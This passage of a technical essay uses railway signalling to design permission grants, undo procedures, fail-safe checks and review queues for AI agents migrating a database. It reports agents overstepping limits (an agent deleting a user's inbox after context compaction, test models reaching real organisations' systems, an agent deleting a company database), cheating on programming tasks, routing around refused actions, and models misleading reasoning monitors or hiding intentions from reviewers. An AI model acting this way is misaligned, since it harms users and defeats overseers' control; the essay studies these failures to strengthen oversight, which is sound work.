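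Even when a compensation exists, it can fail. Suppose the agent can't copy the 300 new orders back to the old database because the billing agent has reserved it. RAC's published procedure stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. This leaves the migration half undone, but it is the right choice here because the next compensation would remove the customer records from the new database while customers were still using it.

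Retrying the compensation is often enough, provided that every attempt uses the same key, as with a forward action, so that a lost reply does not lead to a second refund.

The agent may also have lost the access it needs to undo a step, as with the copied records after step 2. Restoring that access for the whole weekend, in case the agent needs it, would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it.

European railways have a simpler arrangement for emergencies. According to the European Railway Agency's *Reversing (RV)*, track equipment can mark areas where a driver may reverse away from danger without changing cabs. It also sends a maximum distance and speed, and the train brakes automatically if it goes too far. The driver should tell the signaller if possible but does not have to get a new authority first.

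The company could similarly approve an undo grant with each forward grant. For step 4, the undo grant might allow one switch back to the old database, on this router, within two hours of the original switch. The reviewer would read the undo action at the same time as the step, and someone could rehearse it on a test copy. The undo grant could go stale like any other grant, so it would still need a check at the commit point. Nobody has tested such grants on agents.

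### When someone else has built on the effect

On a busy database, many people can use the result of a step within two hours, and the more people use it, the more damage undoing it can do. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with small experiments in which an agent changed something, a second person did legitimate work, and the researchers then undid the agent's change.

In the first test, the agent edited a text file and the second person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test. Another program would restore the copy only if nobody else had changed the file, so it stopped without changing anything. A third program compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this program also stopped without changing the file.

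In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state, but it also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect rollback.

An agent can even undo the wrong change. Git, a common system for tracking changes to code, has a command that removes the latest change. When a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

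One method worked well for undoing changes to single records. The researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the record still held the value the agent had written. If somebody had changed the record since, the undo command left the newer value in place. The researchers ran these changes one after another, so they did not test what happens when two programs write at the same moment.

A check for later changes still misses programs that have only read the data. Suppose the billing agent reads the migrated records and emails invoices based on them. If the migration agent then removes those records, the invoices refer to data that no longer exists. Chang and Geng's system tracks dependencies between the steps of its own workflow, and RAC keeps a log for each agent. Neither would show that a separate billing agent had relied on the data. The database would have to record which agent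 read which records, or both agents' work would have to go through one shared log.

These problems suggest a more cautious procedure than running every compensation automatically:

```
undo(log, stop_at):
    for each completed action after stop_at,
            in the order the reviewer approved:
        if the action had no effect: go on to the next one
        if it has no compensation: stop and ask a person
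        if another program has changed or relied on the result:
            stop and ask a person
        check that the undo grant is still valid
        run the compensation with a fixed key, retrying if needed
        if it fails: stop, keep the targets reserved, tell a person
        otherwise: add the compensation to the log
```

The check for other programs and the compensation have to form one indivisible operation, for the same reason that a forward step and the check before it do. Compensation will usually start with the newest step and work backward, with exceptions such as the correction emails.

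### When a restored agent acts twice

Restoring an agent's memory can fail to remove old effects and can also cause new ones. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 22:00, just before step 5. The agent sends its 6,000 emails and then crashes, and the harness reloads the checkpoint. The agent's notes now show that nobody has received an email, so it starts again from the first customer.

The mail service may not recognise the repeats. A language model rarely writes exactly the same text twice, and the agent may create a new key for each message because it lost the old keys along with its memory. The service would then treat the repeats as 6,000 new requests.

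The defense in ACRFence, a 2026 design by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, is a record of irreversible effects. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the system uses this record to constrain what an agent may retry after a checkpoint is restored. The paper's full title calls the danger a "semantic rollback attack", presumably because someone who could make an agent crash at the right moment might get it to send the same payment twice.

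The record has to be kept outside the checkpoint. If the harness saved and restored it with the agent's state, restoring a checkpoint would erase the emails from the record as well as from the agent's memory. CapLease's count of how often an approved action may happen has to be kept outside the checkpoint for the same reason.

Refusing the repeat is also not enough, because an agent that doesn't know why its emails are blocked may look for another way to send them. After a rollback, RAC updates the agent's context with what failed and what it undid. A harness that loads a checkpoint could similarly give the agent a list of everything it has done since the checkpoint was saved, so that the agent can start with customer 6,001.

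The checkpoint may contain old permissions too. If the reviewer revoked the grant for step 5 at 22:10, an agent restored to its 22:00 state still has a note that it may send the emails. The mail service should therefore check with the approval service, as it would for any other effect, and ignore the agent's note.

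## What should happen when a check, a link or a memory fails

Checking with the approval service works only if the service replies. Suppose the agent is about to switch the traffic on Saturday night, and the router's request for confirmation gets no answer. The reviewer may have withdrawn the grant, or somebody may have unplugged a cable, and the router cannot distinguish between the two.

### Treating silence as a refusal

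Railways dealt with this ambiguity through the track circuit described earlier, which treats a section as clear only while current reaches the detector. A train's axles short-circuit the rails and cut off the current, and a broken wire also cuts it off, so either one keeps other trains out.

Engineers could have built the circuit the other way round, so that a train switched the current on instead of cutting it off. That design would detect trains just as well while everything worked, but if a wire broke, it would show the section as clear even with a train on it.

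A program that checks an agent's permission can follow either design:

```
like the reversed circuit:
    if the approval service replies "revoked": stop
    otherwise: go ahead

like the track circuit:
    if the approval service replies "live" to this request in time: go ahead
    otherwise: stop
```

The two behave identically until the approval service crashes, and then the first lets everything through. By analogy, an agent should never treat a missing answer, an error message, a late reply or a reply to an earlier request as permission. Under this rule, if the approval service is down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, agents that need it lose about 43 minutes of working time.

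The track circuit can also fail dangerously. Pachl points out that heavy rust or dirt on the rails can prevent the short circuit, so the detector still receives current while a train is on the section. This is a wrong-side failure, a fault that makes a system permit what it should forbid. Most railways therefore require a minimum number of trains to run over each track circuit, typically one a day. If none has run, the next driver must enter slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle, unless someone can confirm in another way that the section is clear.

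A company could test its approval service just as regularly. Once a day, a program could ask the service about a grant that someone has revoked for the test. If the service replies "live", the company should stop relying on it until someone finds the fault.

### When a train loses radio contact

A train that receives its movement authority by radio has to detect when messages stop arriving. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the control centre before it reacts. This limit does not apply where the railway knows there is no radio coverage. According to ERA's handbook for drivers, national settings determine whether the train applies emergency braking, applies ordinary braking or does nothing.

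With ordinary braking, the brakes release if a new message arrives. If the train stops without a new authority, the onboard computer cuts the old one back to the train's current position. The driver then needs the signaller's permission to go further.

A train that takes no action when it loses contact must still stop at the end of its authority. But it cannot receive an emergency stop on the way, so the timer limits how long the railway lets it run without contact.

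An agent that loses contact with the approval service could likewise react differently at each step. During the copying, it might continue for a minute on reservations it already holds, since the company can remove the copied records later. It should not send any emails while disconnected. The timer also has to allow for ordinary network faults. If the link drops for five seconds 20 times a day, a three-second timer would interrupt the agent each time. A ten-second timer would avoid those interruptions, but the agent could miss a revocation for up to ten seconds.

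The handbook's rules for some other faults are more lenient. A train whose voice radio has failed may not start a service on a line that requires a radio. If the radio fails on the way, the train may continue its service as long as the driver has another way to reach the signaller. Otherwise, it may go to the nearest place for repair. If the horn fails, the driver continues but must be ready to stop before any level crossing where the driver should sound it. A company could distinguish between starting and continuing a task in the same way. For example, if the agent's activity log stopped working, the agent could finish the table it was copying but not start another.

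### A restart that lost the speed limits

A wrong-side failure can begin with a safe response to another fault. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, trains receive their movement authorities and speed limits by radio. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force near level crossings to give people enough time to see a train coming. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains how the restrictions disappeared.

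Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested part of an authority it had already given up, which now belonged to another train. The computer that issued the authorities restarted, as it was designed to do when it detected such a conflict. Restarts like this happened 10 to 12 times a year.

The computer kept temporary restrictions in volatile memory, so the restart erased them. Permanent speed limits survived because they were in non-volatile memory. A second computer should have resent the temporary restrictions, but the part of its program that did this had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

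The designers had added a human check for this situation. Before trains could run again, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list. But the failed part of the program also supplied the data for that screen. The screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as in force, so everything matched the list. The button for resuming service should have been disabled, but it worked. The only error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally sits.

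Four trains ran over the line the next morning without the restrictions. The first three drivers reported nothing. The fourth drove through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h and then reported a fault. There was no accident.

The signallers did what the procedure required, but their check gave no protection because it depended on the same program as the upload. It may even have made the railway less safe. The supplier had changed the French version of the system to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, but considered this unnecessary on the Cambrian lines because the signallers were checking the screen.

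Following the incident, staff had to re-enter every restriction by hand after a restart and run a test train before resuming normal service. A later procedure replaced this with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check daily that trains are receiving the restrictions.

EU Rail's 2026 draft requires restrictions to be active again after a crash. It also calls for safeguards against falsified data and data that no longer fits the track layout. If a restriction covers only some trains and the system lacks the information to identify them, the restriction applies to every train, though the draft marks this idea for further analysis.

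The approval service for the migration needs the same protection. If it restarts and cannot confirm that its list of revoked grants is complete, it should issue no reservations. The reviewer's screen should show what the router and the databases are enforcing, with the time of the last update. If it showed only what the approval service had sent them, it could show no problem while they enforced something else.

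### When an agent forgets its limit

An agent has a form of volatile memory too. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. The agent can no longer see anything the summary left out.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her agent, the open-source OpenClaw, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but had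 to run to her computer to halt it.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the setup had worked on a test inbox for weeks before the agent deleted the entire real inbox. Yue does not clearly say in her post that the agent deleted everything. Her explanation of the cause is plausible, but no published investigation confirms it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether the explanation could be right. They ran an agent 100 times with a similar inbox and instruction, and compacted its context. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. They then sent it a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the runs.

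| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary had lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Summary had kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The comparison with the period before compaction is imperfect, because the message telling the agent to continue came only after compaction. A fairer test used the same summaries and inboxes but repeated the instruction in that message. The agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. Losing the instruction explains much of the problem, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the message included it.

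The agent in that test used a fairly small open model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in more capable models, though these too are now several versions old. In one set of programming tasks, the agents had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely came back. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

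They also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction to stop after step 3 is of the second kind. An agent can often recover a description of the product from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In the programming tasks, however, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so forgetting was not the reason they cheated.

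Whether a model still follows a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the rule is placed. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, in different ways. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when a rule was an ordinary user instruction, but made no difference when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness kept intact. In much the same way, the Cambrian computer lost the temporary limits and kept the permanent ones. Wang and colleagues kept a separate list of the user's constraints and added it back after each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary summaries.

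For the migration, the harness should therefore give the agent a fresh copy of its grant after every compaction, from the stored record instead of the summary. That reduces mistakes but cannot prevent them all. The harness and the databases provide stronger protection by enforcing the limit regardless of what the agent remembers. If Yue's agent had only been able to read her email, some of its requests would have been refused after it forgot the instruction, but it would not have deleted anything.

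### When a closed boundary is open

Outside enforcement can also fail without anyone noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

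It also faults the models, which tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet and to pursue their task even when this could cause harm. The instructions did not list which systems were part of the exercise, so the models had no explicit limit of the kind a grant provides.

One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because an earlier search had missed the relevant records. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor too. As on the Cambrian lines, the check relied on the same faulty source as what it was checking.

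A company can test a boundary directly, much as the Cambrian staff ran a test train. Before the migration agent starts, a small program in the same environment could try to reach an outside address set up for the test and to write to a test table that the agent's account should not be able to change. Both attempts should fail. If either succeeds, the harness should not start the agent. The program should repeat the test during a long task, since someone may change the network settings while it runs.

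### When stopping does harm

Refusing or stopping isn't always the safe choice, though all these rules treat it as one. An agent that stops halfway through switching traffic to the new database leaves the company worse off than if it had never started the switch or had finished it.

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this kind of mistake in a safeguard. Christopher Meiklejohn runs Zabriskie, an app for people who follow live music, and AI agents write much of its code. He built a gate that accepted a change only if it came with a permit, a file stating the change's scope and risk and pointing to proof that the change worked. In April 2026, nearly every page of the app went blank during a live concert.

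The gate should have stopped the change that caused the crash, but let it through because the change had a valid permit and had passed its tests. Those tests checked a page while it was loading, and the crash happened after loading had finished.

Restoring the old version through the normal process meant passing the gate and its tests, which would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn instead rolled back three releases directly at the hosting company. Earlier, the gate had blocked every change, including the fix for the gate itself. Each attempt to submit a change produced a new proof file, and the gate rejected the attempt because a file had changed.

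This is one developer's account of a small app, but the design problem is general. The gate was fail-safe only as long as leaving the app unchanged was safe. Once the live version was broken, each minute without a change prolonged the outage. Bypassing the gate avoided the delay but left the rollback unchecked. An agent used the same kind of direct access to a hosting company to delete PocketOS's database, so companies should not leave that access open in case they need it.

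### A way back that needs no new approval

The best reply to this objection is to choose limits more carefully. Each grant should end in a state that the company can leave alone until a person is available, without the harm growing quickly. Similarly, EU Rail's draft lets a railway mark an area where trains should avoid stopping, and the system then rejects any movement permission that would end there.

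The end of step 3 is such a state, because customers are still using the old database and the copy only goes out of date gradually. No grant should end in the middle of step 4, which is not such a state. This adds a condition to the earlier rule for placing the limit, which was to weigh the difficulty of undoing work against the drawbacks of waiting.

A fault can still stop the agent between two such states, so the company also needs a way back that someone has approved beforehand. Suppose the traffic switch goes like this:

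1. At 22:00, the old database stops accepting changes, so customers cannot place orders.
2. At 22:03, the final comparison finds that the two databases match.
3. At 22:04, the router asks for permission to make the switch, and the approval service does not reply.

The router correctly blocks the switch, but without another step, customers cannot order anything until someone repairs the approval service. The obvious remedy is to let the old database accept changes again. If that also needs a reply from the approval service, orders stay blocked, which is the same problem as Meiklejohn's gate.

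The undo grant therefore has to be in place before the switch begins, stored where the old database can read it without help. It could contain a deadline and a single action:

```
at 22:10, if nobody has confirmed the switch:
    cancel any pending request to switch
    ask the router where it is sending customers
    if it confirms the old database, with no switch pending:
        let the old database accept changes again
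    otherwise: leave it closed and call a person
```

The database should run this timer itself, since the agent may be what has failed. It must also query the router directly, because the switch may have succeeded even though the confirmation was lost. If it did, opening the old database could let other programs change data that customers no longer see. Because a missing answer does not count as permission, the database stays closed if the router does not reply, and customers may have to wait for an engineer.

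This relaxes the earlier rule that an undo grant normally needs a check with the approval service at the commit point, because that check is impossible here. The reviewer may have withdrawn the grant at 22:05 without the database receiving the withdrawal. The company accepts this risk because the action only restores an arrangement that was working ten minutes earlier, can happen only once, and still depends on the router's current state. The same exception would be much harder to justify for deleting records from the new database.

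Every such exception is also a permission that works while the approval service is down, so an agent trying to finish its task might misuse it. The company should keep the undo grant where the agent cannot access it and limit the grant to restoring the earlier state. It should also rehearse the undo with the approval service switched off, because a test with the service running would not show whether the undo depends on it. Nobody has tested this arrangement on agents, and it works only where people can identify the safe states in advance. An agent that plans as it goes may reach a state that nobody has assessed, where neither stopping nor continuing is known to be safe.

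## How fast review must be, and what happens to reviewers' attention

An agent loses time if it reaches a stopping point before a reviewer has read any further, even if it can stop there safely. How often this happens depends on how long each review takes, including the wait before it begins. Railways do a similar calculation for every section of track.

### How long one train closes a section of track

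Blocking time is the period during which a railway reserves a section of track for one train only. It starts well before the train arrives, because the warning signal must already show that the way is clear when the driver reaches it, or the driver will start to brake.

Pachl divides the blocking time into six parts. Take a train that runs at 40 metres per second, needs 1,600 metres to brake, and has to travel 400 metres past the end of the block before its rear has cleared the block and the overlap. With plausible times for the equipment and the driver, the parts add up like this, in seconds:

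| Part of the blocking time | Lineside signals, 2 km blocks | Cab display, 2 km blocks | Cab display, 400 m blocks | Moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the signal or send the authority | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Driver watches the warning signal | 10 | – | – | – |
| Train approaches the block | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Front of the train crosses the block | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Rest of the train clears the block and overlap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
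| Equipment releases the block | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 70 | 60 |

Moving block, in the last column, reduces the block length to zero. The railway releases the track continuously behind the train, so the time spent crossing a block disappears, but the other parts remain. In this example, shortening the blocks from 2 km to 400 metres saves 40 seconds, and eliminating them saves only another 10. Pachl considers the capacity gain over short blocks moderate, and almost negligible on lines where trains run at different speeds.

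Moving block looks better against older signalling. Van der Meulen (2022), in *Assessing Moving Block Railway Capacity Based on Fixed Block Infrastructure Occupation*, modelled 174 trains on four Dutch corridors. Moving block increased the spare time between trains by an average of 75 seconds, or 60%. Part of that gain came from a shorter approach time, which a cab display can also provide with fixed blocks. The tightest spots moved towards the points, where shorter blocks help less. A North American simulation, *Relative capacity and performance of fixed and moving block control systems*, likewise found that adding signals and a fourth signal indication would bring much of the benefit of moving block.

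Smaller blocks also require more messages. Under moving block, the control centre has to update each train's authority very often. Some railways therefore keep blocks that exist only in the computer, and extend a train's authority only when the train ahead has cleared a whole block.

By analogy, a company gains little by cutting an agent's plan into ever smaller grants. Each extension still has to wait for a reviewer, and the reviewer still has to read it.

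### How far ahead the review must be

Suppose each of an agent's steps takes 30 seconds. A review takes 20 seconds, and each request first spends 120 seconds in the reviewer's queue. The answer arrives 140 seconds after the request, so the harness must send the request while the agent still has at least 140 seconds of permitted work. That distance is the review lead, meaning how far ahead of the agent's current step the review has reached. For a queue of q seconds, a review of r seconds and steps of s seconds, the lead in steps is

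(q + r) / s = (120 + 20) / 30 ≈ 4.7

so the agent needs a lead of five steps. The harness must also send a new request every 30 seconds without waiting for earlier answers. If it sent them one at a time, the reviewer could approve only one step every 140 seconds.

If each review takes 40 seconds, the agent uses up permission faster than the reviewer can grant it, so a head start only delays the point at which the agent has to wait. If the reviewer approves 30 steps before the agent begins, which takes 20 minutes, the agent catches up an hour later, after 120 steps. A shorter plan would finish without waiting.

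The queue depends on how busy the reviewer is. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats requests for approval as a queue with random arrivals. For one reviewer, the standard formula for the average wait is

q = r × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. With 20-second reviews, this gives:

| Reviewer busy | Average time in the queue | Lead for an average request |
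|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40 seconds | 2 steps |
| 86% | 2 minutes | 5 steps |
| 95% | 6 minutes | 14 steps |
| 99% | 33 minutes | 67 steps |

One agent that needs a 20-second review every 30 seconds keeps the reviewer busy 67% of the time. A few requests from other agents are enough to produce the two-minute queue. If requests take up 100% of the reviewer's time, the queue grows without limit.

The average response time is also a poor basis for setting the lead, since some requests take much longer. With the reviewer busy 86% of the time, about a third of answers would take more than 150 seconds, so an agent with a five-step lead would often have to wait. It would need a 14-step lead to get 95% of answers in time.

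*SARC* also requires that when an action can be reversed only for a limited time, the average wait for review be no longer than that time. Otherwise, the review comes too late to be useful, and the company must add reviewers, send them fewer requests or block that kind of action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the system must treat the action as denied.

Reading faster may not help either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which AI drafts take people almost no effort to produce, but people must check them, and any error they miss may come back to the same team. Suppose a reviewer cuts each review from 40 seconds to 20, and as a result one step in 20 comes back and takes ten minutes to repair. The repairs add an average of 30 seconds per step, so each step takes 50 seconds of the reviewer's time, up from 40.

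### What a longer lead costs

A longer lead makes each permission older by the time the agent uses it. If the harness sends a step for review five steps ahead, the approval arrives after 140 seconds and the agent uses it 10 seconds later. With a lead of 14 steps, the approval is 280 seconds old when the agent uses it. A check at the commit point can catch stale permission, but the step then has to go back into the queue.

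The agent may also change its plan. Suppose it rewrites its remaining steps once every 20 steps on average, and each change makes the reviews already done ahead of it worthless. With a lead of five, the reviewer must do 25 reviews for every 20 steps, which takes 500 seconds while the agent works for 600. With a lead of 14, the reviewer must do 34 reviews, which takes 680 seconds, so the agent ends up waiting even though the longer lead was meant to prevent that.

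### Reviewing steps in groups

Grouping steps can help a slow reviewer keep up with the agent. Suppose the reviewer spends 30 of the 40 seconds recalling the task and only 10 reading the step. Reviewing five steps together then takes 30 + 50 = 80 seconds, less than the 150 seconds the agent needs to carry them out.

The last step of the group starts two minutes after the first, so its permission is two minutes older by then. One bad step could also delay four good ones. A grant avoids this delay because the reviewer can set the limit just before the bad step.

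Reviewers may also pay more attention to steps presented as a group than to steps presented one at a time. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, as described earlier, but nobody seems to have tested this by showing reviewers the same steps both ways.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers where they wanted programming agents to pause. Of these, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, 59% wanted a pause when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers. It therefore makes sense to end a group of steps where the stakes rise or the plan changes. In the migration, steps 1 to 3 can form one group, but the traffic switch needs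 its own review.

### What reviewers miss

All this arithmetic assumes that reviewers actually check what they approve. Wu and colleagues found that care in one kind of review may not carry over to another. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference could be due to chance.

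Reviewing the code does not replace reviewing the agent's actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with four kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to look at.

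The 61% is not an error rate, because a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar command. It also comes from developers' descriptions of their own habits, and the sample was not representative. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside tools.

AI companies' approval figures are just as easy to misread. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account by Anthropic, but that may be mostly because so many of the commands are harmless. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them actions they should refuse.

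A browser game did this on a large scale, and is apparently the source of the claim that people miss a third of risky commands. Players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays:

| Kind of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything | 11.7% |
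| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

The most-missed command, which 64.7% of players approved, ran a script with an innocent name. The log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players also blocked harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of old build files.

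In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, far more than the game's players did, even though the players were timed. The players probably did better because they knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command and did not know what the study was measuring, which is closer to real work.

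*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if a reviewer's attention runs down with use, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, five of them dangerous. A filter sends the reviewer the 20 it rates riskiest, which include four of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer, still fresh, catches two of those four. If the reviewer instead has to read all 500 and catches only 10% of the dangerous actions, that stops an average of 0.5 dangerous actions.

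*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. The company has to make sure that a planted error never runs, even if a reviewer approves it. It also needs time to plant enough errors for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

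### Letting software approve routine steps

The usual way to reduce the load is to have software approve the routine actions. Automatic approval is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run without a check.
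2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including operating-system commands and access to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If the filter blocks an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage let through more of the dangerous actions. On the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

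A blocked agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce 20 blocks in a task with 5,000 actions, so a long migration might still have to wait for a person.

OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a similar feature. It runs most actions in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer may approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent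 found another way in four of the refused cases, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

That reviewer approves 99% of the actions it reviews, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve, so a high approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is good. In tests with invented cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it.

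Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Approving an exact action in advance

When a person has to approve an action, the company can still move the review to a time when nobody is waiting for it. Wang's ZeroGate, published in September 2026, does this with a pass that works once, for one exact action. An approval service checks the finished request and signs the pass. Later, other software reconstructs the outgoing request, and a gate checks that it matches the pass and that the pass is still valid. The gate then marks the pass as used and records its decision in a single database operation.

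The idea comes from Suica, the fare card of the Japanese railway company JR East. A station gate processes each card on the spot and sends its data to the central computer later. Suica uses Sony's FeliCa chip, which discards an unfinished change if the passenger pulls the card away too soon. Wang took from this the need to decide exactly which changes must succeed or fail together.

Wang tested ZeroGate on 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's cloud, requesting some passes at the last moment and preparing others beforehand. The table gives times in milliseconds. For 95% of uploads, the final check took no longer than the time shown. The times for the whole process are averages.

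| Uploads at once | Final check, pass requested then | Final check, pass prepared | Whole process, pass requested then | Whole process, pass prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 11 | 53 | 4,257 |
| 8 | 45 | 10 | 131 | 1,577 |
| 32 | 334 | 10 | 484 | 2,013 |

Preparing the passes in advance made the final check faster but the whole process slower, because the prepared passes had to wait their turn. A longer review lead has the same tradeoff. Software did the approving in these tests, so the final check was at most a third of a second faster, which hardly matters to the migration. If a person needs 140 seconds to approve a pass, preparing the one for the traffic switch shortens the time when customers cannot place orders by more than two minutes.

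The pass covers only a request whose details are all known, so it can't be used to approve a step the agent hasn't worked out yet. A matching pass also doesn't prove that the facts behind it are still true. If two regions keep separate records of used passes, each could accept a copy of the same pass.

### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistakes

An automatic reviewer is usually a language model, like the agent, so it may fail to notice just what the agent failed to notice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using several reviewers may therefore help less than it seems. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

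n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more models with that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. The models judged pieces of text rather than an agent's actions, so the correlation could be different for permission checks.

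Evidence is mixed on whether getting the reviewer from another company helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider.

The evidence for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent is stronger. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action they had just taken as safer than the same action presented neutrally, and that the effect was weaker for actions by other models or people. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the company tried including them, the classifier did worse on cases of overstepping.

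Neither measure helps if the reviewer and the agent lack the same fact. The permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested improved greatly once the request stated what the agent could change. A second opinion from a model that had not seen that statement would probably have added little. A written grant gives the reviewer this information.

Another reply is that people are no better at review. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. People and software therefore tended to miss the same ones. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were tired and had nothing at stake, and a database administrator who has to approve one deletion might do much better.

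None of this protects against an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks.

For the migration, the company could use fixed rules to review the copying commands and a classifier to review anything unusual. A person would then have three main decisions to make over the weekend: the traffic switch, the email and the deletion. With so few, the reviewer could spend half an hour on each.
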